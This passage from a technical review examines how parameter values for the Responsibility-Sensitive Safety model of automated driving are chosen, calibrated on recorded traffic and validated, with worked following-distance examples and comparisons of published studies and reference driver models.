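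A car at this speed takes 3.6 s to cover a gap of 89 m. Intel mentions that German drivers commonly leave a gap in metres equal to half their speed in km/h, which would be 45 m here. It concedes that the values may need adjusting for reasonable driving and calls them suggestions open for discussion.

About 25 m of the 89 m comes from the assumption that the car might accelerate during its response time. Intel considered dropping that assumption when the car doesn't plan to accelerate, much as Crisafulli and colleagues later did with their modified rule, but decided against it. The software would also have to account for unplanned acceleration, for instance on a downhill slope. If a regulator adopted the formula as law, the car would have to keep the distance whether or not it planned to accelerate. Intel would rather assume that a car accelerates only up to the speed limit, which would remove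 the same 25 m for a car already driving at the limit.

Intel gives informal reasons for its numbers. The two braking rates come from a rule of thumb used in German driving schools. Intel was wary of widening the difference between them, because a car that assumes that it brakes weakly and everyone else brakes hard cannot join dense traffic. This concern for usefulness influenced a number that appears in the proof as a fact about other drivers.

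This is even clearer in the sideways values, which Intel worked out backwards from the width of a lane. A car 2 m wide in the middle of a 3 m lane has half a metre on each side. If it drifts sideways for 2 s (the response time Intel assumes for human drivers) at the assumed maximum acceleration of 0.2 m/s², it moves 0.4 m. If it then brakes sideways at 0.8 m/s², it stops after another 0.1 m, exactly at the line. With these values, two cars can pass each other in adjacent lanes without breaking the rule. But a driver who crosses a 3 m lane in 5 s has to accelerate sideways at about 0.5 m/s², more than twice the assumed maximum, so an ordinary lane change begun while the ego vehicle is alongside would violate the assumption.

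Research papers offer many more numbers, but the numbers describe different things. *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* (2025), a paper about remotely driven cars that lose their connection, lists several published braking rates. Two papers use 6.0 and 6.5 m/s² as a maximum or for emergencies. Another found an average of 2.42 m/s² in ordinary braking, with outliers up to 5.17 m/s². The list also includes a "reasonable foreseeable" value of 2.0145 m/s², which exactly matches the hardest braking that Certad and colleagues found for lead vehicles on the Aachen campus. Anyone taking a number from such a list for a 90 km/h road should first find out where it was measured.

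The literature review that accompanies IEEE 2846 has the same difficulty with pedestrians. It covers 30 documents, which report a mix of averages and maxima from junctions and laboratories. In one laboratory study, nobody walked faster than 1.8 m/s, but in another study that was the average speed of people crossing a junction illegally.

The choice greatly affects how the car has to drive. A car at 50 km/h, with the response time, acceleration and braking of the running example, takes 3.1 s to stop. In that time a person walking at 1.5 m/s covers 4.7 m, and a person running at the review's highest figure, 12.4 m/s, covers 39 m. If the model assumes the running speed instead of the walking speed, the car has to allow for anybody within 39 m of its path, including people still indoors, and not just the people at the kerb.

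### Fitting the values to recorded driving

A developer can choose their own values instead of using other people's by fitting the model to data, which is called *calibration*. Certad and colleagues used the simplest method, taking the most extreme value in under three hours of drone recordings. More recording can only make such a value more extreme, and a single error can determine it. The highest speed among 1,464 pedestrian crossings was 8.24 m/s (30 km/h), which may have been a student sprinting or a tracking error.

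The method does not work for minimum braking. IEEE 2846 requires a lower bound on the braking of a driver behind the ego vehicle, and the lowest value in the recordings was 0.0001 m/s². At 25 m/s, a driver who braked that gently would need over 3,000 km to stop. The recorded driver was barely slowing down and had no reason to brake harder. Recordings of ordinary traffic contain few emergencies, so they provide little evidence of how weakly people brake in one.

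In two papers in Transportation Research Part C, researchers instead chose RSS parameter values by their results on recordings of everyday driving from the Shanghai Naturalistic Driving Study. *Calibration and evaluation of the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety model of autonomous car-following maneuvers* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) covers one car following another. *Calibration and evaluation of responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS) in automated vehicle performance* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) covers cars that cut in.

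Liu and colleagues took 200 cut-ins in which the time to collision (the time until two vehicles would collide if both kept their current speeds) had fallen below 3 s. They rebuilt each event in a simulator and replaced the human driver with adaptive cruise control, once with RSS and once without. With RSS, the average time to collision was 2.86 s longer than with the human drivers and 0.94 s longer than with cruise control alone. The cars also spent 1.34 s less in danger than with the human drivers and 0.65 s less than with cruise control alone.

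The comparison with cruise control is more informative than the comparison with the human drivers. Liu and colleagues selected the 200 events because the human drivers had come close to a crash, so almost any other driver would have looked better on average in the same situations.

Wang, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *Pedestrian Safety in an Automated Driving Environment*, extracted nearly 400 conflicts between cars and pedestrians from 8,000 trips in the same driving study. They simulated those in which the pedestrian crossed the car's path. They then used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and recombines the best candidates, to search for parameter values that would maximize the car's safety while minimizing its conservatism. In the simulations, the calibrated car was safer than both human drivers and automatic emergency braking.

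Greater safety comes with more conservative driving, so an algorithm of this type produces a set of compromises in which neither can improve without worsening the other, and somebody still has to choose one. Good results in the simulated conflicts also don't show that the parameter values are true bounds on what people do. If nobody in the data braked harder than 0.7 g, an assumed limit of 0.7 g on the lead vehicle's braking will score well because it shortens the gap and never leads to a crash in the simulations.

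Different parameter values can also fit the same data. When both vehicles travel at 25 m/s, the formula gives a gap of 40.5 m for a response time of 1.0 s and a lead-vehicle braking limit of 0.61 g, and the same gap for 0.5 s and 1 g. Data on gaps at that speed therefore cannot distinguish the two sets. The sets give different gaps in other conditions: 17.3 m and 11.5 m when both vehicles travel at 10 m/s, and 92.8 m and 72.4 m when the ego vehicle approaches a stationary car at 25 m/s. Calibration therefore needs data from many speeds or an independent measurement of the response time.

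Some researchers change the formula as well as its values. In *Efficiency performance and safety evaluation of the responsibility-sensitive safety*, Hassanin, Wang and colleagues (2022) found RSS overly conservative on Shanghai freeways. They replaced the maximum acceleration with the car's acceleration at the previous time step and added a gap for standing traffic. In simulation the cars drove faster and closer together, and in one version the average minimum time to collision in most near-crashes still rose from 1.65 s to 4.08 s. But the previous acceleration doesn't limit the next one, so a car that has been cruising can accelerate during its response time and end up with too short a gap. The rule that Crisafulli and colleagues proved safe avoids this by permitting an acceleration only if the gap is long enough for it.

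Arizona's Institute of Automated Mobility (IAM), whose members include Mobileye, set up a project to define and validate values for a set of driving-safety metrics. According to IAM's *Naturalistic Driving Behavior*, the institute will look for the "best representative values" in existing American driving data. The project's named experts are Yan Chen and Maria Elli, who also worked on *RSS Model Calibration and Evaluation for AV Driving Safety* (Huang, Elli and colleagues, 2021), which calibrates RSS by optimisation on data from Los Angeles. The calibration uses both safe driving and dangerous moments and checks them against each other, so it doesn't need a large collection of crashes. However, representative values are a questionable aim for some parameters. The value for the lead vehicle's maximum braking, for example, has to cover the hardest braking the automated vehicle should be ready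 for, and a representative driver brakes far more gently.

More recent work adapts the values to current traffic. *SafeCast* (2025), a system for predicting how vehicles will move, infers limits on braking and acceleration from the recent paths of surrounding road users, so that the limits are not overly conservative. This makes sense for prediction but would be dangerous as the basis of a guarantee, because a driver who has braked gently for the past few seconds may still brake at 1 g when a deer appears.

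### Worst case or percentile

All these methods require a choice between assuming the worst that is physically possible and assuming the worst that happens more often than some chosen rate. For the lead vehicle's braking, assuming the physical worst case is practical. With a limit of 12 m/s² and the other values of the running example, the required following distance is 46.3 m, which is less than the 50 m of the two-second rule. A developer whose car responds in half a second and brakes well therefore has little reason to assume weaker braking by the lead vehicle.

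Developers don't have that option for other quantities, as the example of sprinting pedestrians shows. Human response time has no physical maximum, because a driver who has fallen asleep may never respond. In such cases, the developer has to accept some rate at which people will exceed the bound.

*A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (De Gelder and Op den Camp, 2023) shows how to choose parameter values openly. They define a situation as reasonably foreseeable if a car would meet it more often than a chosen number of times per hour. They count how often a type of scenario occurs, then find the bound that drivers exceed only at the chosen rate.

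The data came from 63 hours of driving by 20 experienced drivers on one 50 km route. The vehicle ahead slowed down 1,300 times, or 20.6 times an hour. The bound therefore has to cover 99.51 per cent of these events for a threshold of 0.1 per hour, and 99.95 per cent for a threshold of 0.01 per hour.

Very few events lie that far out, so the bound depends on how the statistician estimates the tail. De Gelder and Op den Camp tried two methods. Kernel density estimation places a small bell curve on every recorded event and adds the curves up. Extreme value theory uses only the hardest tenth of the braking events and fits a curve that, under mild conditions, describes the extremes of almost any distribution.

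Their results are average decelerations over a whole braking event. RSS limits braking at every moment, so the peak matters more. De Gelder and Op den Camp model the speed as part of a sine wave, which makes the peak π/2 times the average. The last column of the table below uses that peak as the lead vehicle's braking limit in the running example, with the correction for collisions during braking where it applies.

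| Method | Exceeded | Average braking | Peak braking | Safe distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme value theory | 0.1 times an hour | 2.34 m/s² | 3.7 m/s² | 3.3 m |
| Kernel density | 0.1 times an hour | 3.01 m/s² | 4.7 m/s² | 7.3 m |
| Extreme value theory | 0.01 times an hour | 3.36 m/s² | 5.3 m/s² | 13.2 m |
| Kernel density | 0.01 times an hour | 5.41 m/s² | 8.5 m/s² | 35.6 m |

The same 63 hours of driving thus support a safe distance of 3 m or of 36 m. The methods differ most at 0.01 per hour, or once in 100 hours, which is longer than the whole recording, so both are extrapolating. Using the average instead of the peak would shorten the distances further, from 35.6 m to 14.6 m in the last row. These differences clearly illustrate the warning by De Gelder and Op den Camp, in *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems*, that the way an assessor parameterises a scenario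 has a significant influence.

At a rate of once in 100 hours, a fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving eight hours a day, would meet such braking 80 times a day. Most of those events would end harmlessly, because a crash also requires the car to be near its minimum gap and to respond about as badly as the model allows. Still, the threshold is far from Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' target of one fatality per billion hours, and nobody can estimate how far without knowing how often those other conditions coincide.

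A percentile range does not account for how often a scenario occurs. *Defining Reasonably Foreseeable Parameter Ranges Using Real-World Traffic Data* (Nakamura, Muslim and colleagues, 2022) fits distributions to traffic data and, as de Gelder and Op den Camp describe it, takes a range that covers, for example, 99 per cent of cases. Japan's car manufacturers also base foreseeable ranges on recorded traffic, in JAMA's *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework Ver4.0*. At the event rates from the 63 hours, a car would meet a lead vehicle outside a 99 per cent range about once in five hours. Cut-ins were rarer, at 4.7 an hour, so it would meet one outside the 99 per cent range for cut-ins about once in 21 hours, a quarter as often.

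IEEE 2846's definition of "reasonably foreseeable" is not enough to set the bound, because it requires only a "credible or measurable" rate. Any event recorded even once has a measurable rate, so on a literal reading the bound should cover every event in the data. On any other reading, someone has to choose a threshold. De Gelder and Op den Camp's method includes a parameter for this threshold, but they use 0.1 and 0.01 only as illustrations. Koopman and colleagues object to treating a value that is only probably the worst as the worst case, because this "simply buries the problem".

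A lower bound also puts at risk people who don't benefit from it. Suppose a developer assumes that lead vehicles brake at no more than 5.3 m/s², and the car follows at 13.2 m. Its passengers lose less time to drivers who cut into the gap, which makes the developer's product more attractive. If the driver in front then brakes at 9 m/s² for a child, people in both cars may be hurt. The passengers at least chose the car, whereas the driver in front didn't choose the bound and has no way of knowing it. Under RSS, that driver is still responsible for the crash. A regulator who fixes the value, as Germany did, makes the same trade-off for everybody, but does so in public and can be voted out.

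### What IEEE 3321 recommends

IEEE 3321-2024, a recommended practice published in April 2025, gives guidance on values for the bounds in IEEE 2846 but prescribes no numbers. It covers how to identify values for a given context, update them as a scenario develops, and validate the selection by analysing the safety-related model's output (IEEE, 2025).

IEEE's *Recommended Practice for the Application of Assumptions on Reasonably Foreseeable Behavior* specifies that the context includes the type of scenario, information about the road and the objects that matter for safety. For the running example, an engineer would look for data on how hard cars brake on dry roads with a 90 km/h speed limit. If the lead vehicle were a loaded lorry, a lower limit on its assumed braking might be justified.

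Updating the values needs care because the theorem assumes that they stay fixed. Suppose it starts to rain while the ego vehicle is 40.5 m behind the lead vehicle, and the software lowers the ego vehicle's assumed braking from 0.6 g to 0.4 g. The safe distance rises to 70.3 m, so a gap that was just long enough is now almost 30 m too short. If the ego vehicle immediately brakes at 0.4 g while the lead vehicle keeps its speed, the gap is safe again after about a second, mainly because a slower car needs less room, but the guarantee doesn't hold during that second. A developer can avoid this by changing the values before the conditions change, for example when rain is forecast.

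Developers validate the chosen values by comparing the model's output with performance objectives they choose. They might check how often the car would have classified ordinary traffic as dangerous, or how large a gap it would have kept. This helps find values that make the car undrivable. It is weaker evidence that the assumptions are true, because two wrong values can produce a sensible output, as 1.0 s and 0.61 g do at 25 m/s. Measuring how hard people brake and how quickly the car responds tests the assumptions directly.

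### Dividing the ODD into small regions

A single set of values for a whole ODD has to cover the worst conditions in it. Koopman and colleagues propose avoiding this by dividing the ODD into small regions, which they call micro-ODDs or µODDs, each with its own bounds and its own proof. Their example divides the ODD by the braking of the two cars and uses the same speeds, response time and acceleration as the running example. The table below gives some of their safe distances in metres.

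| Lead vehicle's braking | Ego 0.05–0.1 g | Ego 0.1–0.3 g | Ego 0.4–0.5 g | Ego 0.6–1.0 g | Ego above 1 g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.3 g | 621.0 | 263.8 | 5.2 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| 0.3–0.5 g | 663.5 | 306.3 | 38.4 | 8.8 | 2.6 |
| 0.5–0.6 g | 674.1 | 316.9 | 49.1 | 19.3 | 3.6 |
| 0.7–1.0 g | 695.3 | 338.2 | 70.3 | 40.5 | 16.7 |
| Above 1 g | 727.2 | 370.0 | 102.2 | 72.4 | 48.6 |

Each distance is for the worst case in its region, where the ego vehicle brakes as weakly and the lead vehicle as strongly as the region allows. The running example's 40.5 m therefore covers every case where the ego vehicle brakes at 0.6 g or more and the lead vehicle at 1 g or less. In the bottom row, the lead vehicle's braking has no upper limit, so the distance is calculated as if that vehicle stops instantly.

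A developer who wanted one distance for the whole table would have to use 727 m, a gap of 29 s. With regions, the car keeps 40.5 m on a dry road and saves the enormous distances for ice. (The distances for ice are somewhat too long, because a car that cannot brake harder than 0.1 g for lack of grip cannot accelerate at 0.3 g either. Allowing for that reduces the 727 m to 675 m.)

Koopman and colleagues also point out that engineers can turn the worst case of each region into a physical test, so that the proof and the test cover the same situation. A developer can start with a few very cautious regions, such as driving below 20 km/h almost everywhere, and add faster ones as evidence accumulates. For conditions outside the ODD, the car needs defensive regions in which it usually stops.

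Narrower regions allow shorter gaps but require more precise information about braking ability. On ice, the table gives 621 m even if the lead vehicle cannot brake harder than 0.3 g, because the ego vehicle might manage only 0.05 g. If the ego vehicle could determine that the lead vehicle could brake at no more than 0.1 g and that its own brakes would achieve at least 0.09 g, 91 m would be enough. To use that region, it would have to measure its grip on the ice to within 0.01 g. Koopman and colleagues therefore advise splitting a region only if the split shortens the distance in a common situation and the ego vehicle can usually determine which part applies.

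The right column of the table is easier to identify than the right row, because a car can test its own brakes but not those of the car in front. Koopman and colleagues suggest that a car test its own brakes now and then. The lead vehicle's appearance may not reveal how hard it can brake, since racing tyres look much like ordinary ones. A radio message from the lead vehicle could help, but some vehicles will send none and others may send a wrong one. Until that changes, a cautious developer has to use the lower rows for most traffic and will gain mainly from knowing the ego vehicle's condition.

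A mistake about the region can be as dangerous as a bad value. Suppose the software assumes that the ego vehicle can brake at 0.6 g or harder, but the road is wet and it manages only 0.4 g. The vehicle then follows at 40.5 m when it needs 70.3 m. If the lead vehicle brakes at 1 g at the worst moment, the ego vehicle hits it at 15 m/s, or 55 km/h. The proof for each region is still correct, but the software was using the wrong region.

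Koopman and colleagues want the car to choose its region by Bayesian reasoning, which combines sensor data with prior expectations. Near freezing, after rain, the car should behave as if there were patches of ice even if it has detected none, and it should slow down before a bridge, where the road freezes first. A ball rolling into the street makes it much more likely that a child will appear, so the car should switch to a region with very low speeds. They leave the mathematics of these switches to future work, which is a large omission because the safety of the scheme depends on how often the car picks a region whose assumptions are too optimistic.

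*VLM-CASE* (2026) replaces the fixed regions with a continuous adjustment. A vision-language model, an AI system that interprets images and text, assesses the conditions, and the RSS formula then limits the ego vehicle's assumed braking to what the reported road surface allows. Poor visibility adds a further margin that grows with speed and falls to zero when visibility is perfect. Both precautions would fail if the system reported black ice on a clear morning as a dry road with a grip of 0.7. With the other values of the running example, the formula would give a following distance of 32 m, with no visibility margin. The car would need 338 m if the ice allowed it to brake at only 0.1 g and the lead vehicle had already reached dry asphalt.

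## Checking the model against recorded traffic

Recordings of ordinary traffic are the obvious way to check whether a model's assumptions and values fit the real world, but work on this comparison is much less advanced than the proofs. In 2021 Huang and colleagues observed that the link between safety models for automated vehicles and naturalistic driving data, which come from instrumented cars, drones and roadside cameras, was not well explored. Later studies have mainly clarified why the comparison is difficult.

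### What a valid model would have to show

In a model such as RSS, a warning is the moment when the gap becomes shorter than the safe distance. A model with particular values would be valid for a road if recordings from that road showed that

- road users rarely exceed the assumed bounds, such as 1 g for the lead vehicle's braking
- warnings come before real conflicts, early enough for a response
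- harmless driving causes few warnings
- all of this also holds on recordings that nobody used to choose the values.

Passing one of these tests can easily make a model do worse on another. If a developer assumes that lead vehicles can stop instantly, hardly any driver will exceed that bound, but the model will warn constantly in dense traffic. *Which Trajectory Is Safer?* (2026) mentions an extreme case from a benchmark for simulated road users, in which a vehicle that never moves has a collision rate of zero but is not safe.

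Warnings before conflicts are weak evidence for a model unless warnings are less common at other times. Suppose drivers on a busy road are closer than the model's safe distance 60 per cent of the time. A warning would then precede about 60 per cent of crashes even if short gaps were unrelated to crashes.

The test on fresh data should also use different drivers, and preferably different roads, from the data used to fit the model. A camera that takes 25 pictures a second records long runs of almost identical situations. If researchers split the pictures at random, the test will contain near-copies of the data used to fit the model.

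### How often ordinary drivers are too close

Most comparisons measure how often human drivers would break a distance rule. The rates range from 1 to more than 60 per cent, largely because the rules differ.

*Distance-related behaviour on motorways* (2024), by UDV, the accident research body of Germany's insurers, uses drone recordings from 20 places on open motorway, each filmed for three hours in total. On two-lane sections, more than 60 per cent of the gaps in the left-hand lane were shorter than two seconds, compared with 23 per cent in the right-hand lane. In the left-hand lane, 28 per cent were shorter than one second.

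UDV did not apply RSS, but its figures can be roughly compared with what RSS requires. With the values from the car-following example, two cars at the same speed need a gap of 1.6 s at 25 m/s, almost 2 s at 35 m/s and more than 1 s at any speed. The roughly 28 per cent of drivers in the left-hand lane who kept less than a second were therefore too close for RSS, unless the car in front was pulling away. At motorway speeds, so were most of those who kept between one and two seconds. Intel's default values require at least 2.8 s at any speed, which would make well over 60 per cent of the drivers in that lane too close.

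The picture changes if the follower reacts like a machine. Althoff and Lösch, in *Can Automated Road Vehicles Harmonize with Traffic Flow*, used camera recordings of about 8,500 vehicles on an American highway and a boulevard from June 2005. They kept every recorded gap and changed only the follower's reaction time. With 2 s, their figure for human drivers, 61 per cent of the gaps on the highway and 52 per cent on the boulevard were too short. With 0.3 s, their figure for an automated vehicle, the shares fell to 1 and 3 per cent. (They left out gaps longer than five times the safe distance.)

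These low shares depend on Althoff and Lösch's assumption, which RSS does not make, that both cars brake at 8 m/s². They reason that grip varies little between tyres on the same road in the same weather. At 25 m/s and with a reaction time of 0.3 s, their formula requires a gap of only 7.5 m. With the same response time and the other values of the running example, RSS requires 32.7 m. If the follower manages only 7 m/s² while the lead vehicle reaches 8 m/s², the gap in Althoff and Lösch's formula grows from 7.5 m to 13.1 m.

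Hekmatnejad, Yaghoubi and colleagues came closer to testing RSS itself in *Encoding and Monitoring Responsibility Sensitive Safety Rules for Automated Vehicles* (2019). They translated its rules into signal temporal logic, a formal language for describing how measured quantities change over time. One statement sets out the proper response when the gap between two cars becomes too short, and a program can check it against every pair of neighbouring cars.

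Hekmatnejad and colleagues checked the model against 29 recorded motorway scenarios with an average of 48 cars, and they could follow each car for about 7 s. Human drivers violated the rules in 5.9 per cent of the monitored cases. The figure rose to 12.3 per cent when the researchers added a rule for cars that were already too close, both lengthwise and sideways.

Both figures are surprisingly low, since the chosen values require a gap of 78 m at 25 m/s. They are low because the check counts only a wrong response to a short gap as a violation, not the short gap itself. Before the extra rule, there were 722 violations. In 194 of them the car behind did not brake hard enough, and in 449 a car accelerated sideways beyond the limit.

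The count also depends heavily on the parameters. Hekmatnejad and colleagues tried nine sets of values on one busy scenario and found between 20 and 902 violations. At 25 m/s, the most lenient set gives a safe distance of 0.7 m and the strictest gives 476 m. The lowest count is not evidence of safe driving, because in that set the ego vehicle is assumed to brake harder than the lead vehicle. The original formula can then miss a collision during braking, and the correction by Koopman and colleagues raises the distance to 3.1 m. Hekmatnejad and colleagues, whose work Intel supported with a gift, conclude that regulators have a role in finding meaningful values.

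*Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (Bogdoll, Nekolla and colleagues, 2022) studied following distances in a much larger dataset, Waymo Open Motion, but used the American three-second rule instead of RSS. A driver scores 1 if no vehicle is within three seconds ahead and proportionally less if one is, so a gap of 1.5 s scores 0.5. The average over 14 million data points from six cities was 0.867, and more than half of the drivers scored 1. That share includes drivers with an empty road ahead, so it overstates how many people keep three seconds behind another car.

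When both cars travel at 50 km/h, the RSS distance in the running example is 17.5 m, which corresponds to a score of 0.42. Bogdoll and colleagues found hardly any drivers below 0.4, so most drivers in these cities probably kept the RSS distance most of the time. But each score is an average over a scene, so a scene with a dangerous second or two can still score well. Some of the lowest scores came from perception errors in the data, such as vehicles that appear to overlap.

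The table sets each rule beside the gap it requires when both cars drive at 25 m/s.

| Study | Rule | Required gap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UDV | Two seconds | 50 m | 23 to over 60 per cent of gaps too short on two-lane sections, depending on the lane |
| Althoff and Lösch | Equal braking, 2 s delay | 50 m | 52 and 61 per cent of gaps too short |
| Althoff and Lösch | Equal braking, 0.3 s delay | 7.5 m | 3 and 1 per cent of gaps too short |
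| Hekmatnejad and colleagues | RSS response to a short gap | 78 m | Wrong response in 5.9 to 12.3 per cent of cases |
| Bogdoll and colleagues | Three seconds | 75 m | Fewer than half of drivers ever too close |

### Why a short gap refutes neither driver nor model

If a driver follows 25 m behind another car at 25 m/s, the gap is far shorter than the 40.5 m that RSS requires. Yet even if this driver responds as badly as RSS allows, the cars will collide only if the one in front brakes harder than 6.6 m/s², which almost never happens in ordinary traffic. *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles* (Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink, 2021) reports that the hardest braking in highD, a dataset of drone recordings from German motorways, is 6.63 m/s². A driver at 25 m/s could therefore stay 25 m behind practically every car in the dataset without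 a crash, and RSS would class the situation as dangerous the whole time.

That record would not contradict RSS, because the safe distance is meant to cover a lead vehicle braking at up to 1 g. The RSS warning also would not show that the driver was reckless, since the driver might be watching the brake lights several cars ahead or might brake much harder than 0.6 g when necessary.

Drivers who follow closely might also pay more attention. *Driving Behavior and Safety Targets* (Olleja, 2026), a doctoral thesis from Chalmers University of Technology, tests this idea on more than 6,000 hours of driving. Cameras recorded when drivers looked away from the road, and simulations estimated how often those glances would lead to a rear-end crash. At a gap of 0.7 s, drivers adapted their glances enough to cut the estimated risk by about a quarter, but it remained substantially higher than at longer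 gaps. Close following is therefore dangerous, even though most people who do it on any given day don't crash.

Accident records support this only in part. Of the 61,445 injury accidents that UDV counts on German motorways from 2017 to 2019, 39 per cent had insufficient distance among the recorded driving errors. But police probably record that error after a rear-end collision whatever the gap was a minute earlier. UDV's drone recordings are a more independent check. Half were made at accident black spots and half at control points. In the left-hand lane of three-lane sections, 43 per cent of gaps were under two seconds at the black spots, compared with 52 per cent at the control points. If short gaps explained why the black spots had more accidents, the black spots should have had the higher share.

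Other differences between the places may have hidden an effect, but a developer could not use these figures to argue that RSS warnings identify the places where people crash.

Some recordings would be evidence against a model. If lead vehicles regularly braked harder than 1 g, the model's 1 g limit would be too low. If two cars collided although every bound held and the gap had been safe according to the model, the equations or the measurements would be wrong. If warnings were no more common before crashes than at other times, the model would predict danger poorly, even if its theorem were sound.

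### What the recordings leave out

Crashes, the events that matter most, are almost absent from naturalistic data. The American study SHRP2 monitored more than 3,000 volunteer drivers for up to three years. In *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval*, Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2025) searched the SHRP2 database for safety-critical events in which another car cut in and found 685, of which three were crashes.

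Researchers therefore often use near misses instead. *An Approach to Systematic Data Acquisition and Data-Driven Simulation* (2024) describes a project that searched accident and police records for places where relevant accidents are common, so that it could record near misses there. The project also proposes checking whether randomly varying the recorded near misses, within limits taken from the data, produces accidents that roughly match the real accident statistics.

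The check is necessary because artificial crashes can be misleading. Olleja generated crashes from highD and from SHRP2 near misses by replacing each driver who had braked with one who never reacted, and compared them with reconstructions of real German rear-end crashes. Both sets of artificial crashes were less severe than the real ones. Those from highD also left more time to react, while those from SHRP2 left about as little time as the real crashes. In simulation, automatic emergency braking prevented a larger share of the artificial crashes than of the real ones. For the same reason, a safety model tested only on everyday driving may look better than it is.

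The real crashes also differed in kind. In more than half of them, the lead vehicle did not brake, but was already moving more slowly or standing still when the car behind hit it. The RSS formula covers this case, since the safe distance grows as the lead vehicle's speed falls. But recordings of cars following one another at similar speeds hardly test how well the formula handles it.

Camera recordings also don't show a car's maximum braking capacity, only the braking it used. If a developer took the hardest braking recorded in highD as the lead vehicle's limit, the safe distance in the running example would fall from 40.5 m to 25.3 m. If a lead vehicle then braked at 1 g to avoid a child, the ego vehicle could hit it at 13 m/s, or 48 km/h.

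Extreme values are also the most likely to be measurement errors. Siebinga and colleagues report a maximum acceleration of 20 m/s² in highD, about 2 g, which no ordinary car can reach. Calculating acceleration from positions easily produces such errors. With ten positions a second and no smoothing, a 5 cm error in one position produces a false acceleration of 10 m/s². Hekmatnejad and colleagues found ten cases in which a lead vehicle appeared to brake harder than 10 m/s². These may have been real emergency stops, but because positions were sampled every tenth of a second, they may equally have been small position errors.

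The recorded drivers were also surrounded by other human drivers, and people may behave differently around an automated vehicle. They may cut in more readily if they expect it to give way, or keep further away if they don't trust it. Replaying a recording cannot show which. In the simulations by Althoff and Lösch and by Olleja and colleagues, the other cars follow their recorded paths whatever the ego vehicle does. Being recorded may also change how people drive. Siebinga and colleagues prefer drone data for this reason, since volunteers in instrumented cars know that they are being watched.

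Results from one place may not hold in another. Bogdoll and colleagues, who work in Germany, used American data because they considered the German datasets too small and the two countries' traffic laws similar enough. Drivers in the American data obeyed speed limits more closely than the researchers had expected, which they took as a sign of a difference from German roads. Connected Automated Driving's *Bringing Human Behaviour into Automated Driving Validation* (2026) lists culture among the influences on driving, along with traffic conditions, perceived risk and personal preference. It reports that a European project, BERTHA, has developed new driver models to represent this variety.

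The differences are large even within one country, as UDV found between two lanes of the same motorways. The drivers in a sample matter too. In the SHRP2 events that Olleja and colleagues analysed, 66 per cent of the drivers were younger than 35, compared with 32 per cent of licensed American drivers.

### Different values, same gap

In validation, as in calibration, even perfect recordings of the gaps between vehicles might not be enough to determine which of several sets of parameter values is right. Statisticians call such parameters *non-identifiable*.

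The table compares three sets of values. The acceleration during the response time is 0.3 g in each.

| | Set A | Set B | Set C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response time | 0.5 s | 1.0 s | 0.5 s |
| Ego vehicle's minimum braking | 0.6 g | 0.6 g | 0.5 g |
| Lead vehicle's maximum braking | 1 g | about 0.61 g | about 0.73 g |
| Safe distance, both at 25 m/s | 40.5 m | 40.5 m | 40.5 m |
| Safe distance, ego at 25 m/s and lead at 15 m/s | 61 m | 74 m | 69 m |

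On a motorway where everybody drives at 25 m/s, all three sets would give exactly the same warnings. Their false alarm rates and their records of warning before crashes would therefore be identical, and no analysis of those warnings could favour one set over another. But the sets make different assumptions about how vehicles behave. Set B assumes that no lead vehicle brakes harder than about 0.61 g, which is false on any dry road.

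The sets give different results when the lead vehicle is slower. If a car at 25 m/s is 65 m behind a lorry at 15 m/s, the situation is safe under set A and dangerous under sets B and C. Which set requires the longer gap can also depend on speed. When both cars drive at 10 m/s, set B requires a longer gap than set A, but at 35 m/s set A requires 68 m and set B 56 m. Validation, like calibration, therefore needs recordings at many speeds, including approaches to slower vehicles. Such approaches are common in real crashes but scarce in recordings of dense traffic.

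More varied recordings help to distinguish the formulas, but they don't establish how hard a car can brake. If drivers prefer gaps that happen to match set B, then set B describes their habits. The gap they need if the car in front brakes at 1 g depends on physics, not preference. To decide between the sets, engineers have to measure the quantities directly, including how hard ordinary cars brake in an emergency stop.

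### Reference drivers as a parallel

Regulators have already included models with fixed delays and thresholds in rules, and researchers have tested these models on real traffic conflicts. A *reference driver model* represents a careful and competent human driver with whom an assessor compares an ADS. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, includes two such models as guidance on which collisions a human could have prevented.

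One of the two models, developed in Japan, starts to respond when a car in the next lane strays more than 0.375 m from the centre of that lane. After 1.15 s it brakes at up to 7.6 m/s², but only if the time to collision is below 2 s. The other, the Fuzzy Safety Model, predicts whether the paths of the two cars will cross. It brakes in proportion to the risk, gently at first and at up to 6 m/s² if a crash is close.

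Olleja and colleagues tested both models on 38 near-crashes from SHRP2 in which another car cut in. They reconstructed the movements from video, removed the human driver's braking and let each model control the car in simulation. Without any braking, 24 of the 38 events would have ended in a collision.

| | Human drivers | Japanese model | Fuzzy Safety Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 0 | 3 | 0 |
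| Median start of braking | – | 0.5 s after the human | 0.7 s before the human |
| Braking began while the other car was still fully in its own lane | 63 per cent | 35 per cent | 71 per cent |

The percentages and median for the Japanese model exclude four events in which it did not brake at all, none of which ended in a crash. All three of its collisions happened in cut-ins with a high sideways speed. The model waits equally long however fast the other car moves across, whereas the human drivers had apparently responded to the urgency. The Fuzzy Safety Model was sometimes too cautious. In five events it braked more than 2 s before the human driver, and once it braked for a car two lanes away.

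The comparison is somewhat biased against the models because it used only near-crashes, in which the human drivers had by definition avoided a collision. A sample that included crashes might have contained some that the models would have prevented. Olleja and colleagues also left out distracted drivers and drivers who had steered away, and they recommend using crashes as well as near-crashes in future tests. The three collisions still count against the models, because a model of a competent driver should avoid a collision in a cut-in where an ordinary volunteer did.

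The earlier assessment of these models, by a group that included developers of the Fuzzy Safety Model, used only everyday driving from highD. It could show that the model often brakes for cars that never leave their lane, but not how either model performs in an emergency. The same limit applies to RSS as long as researchers compare it mainly with ordinary traffic.

Defenders of reference models can reply that these models set a standard and do not describe how people drive. In *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2023) argue that a model controlling the surrounding cars in a simulation should behave like real drivers, including careless ones, while a reference model should recognise risk in time and respond skilfully. They therefore want developers to base reference models on skilled drivers in critical situations. The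 Japanese model is consistent with this approach, since its developers took its values from emergency-braking experiments with trained drivers.

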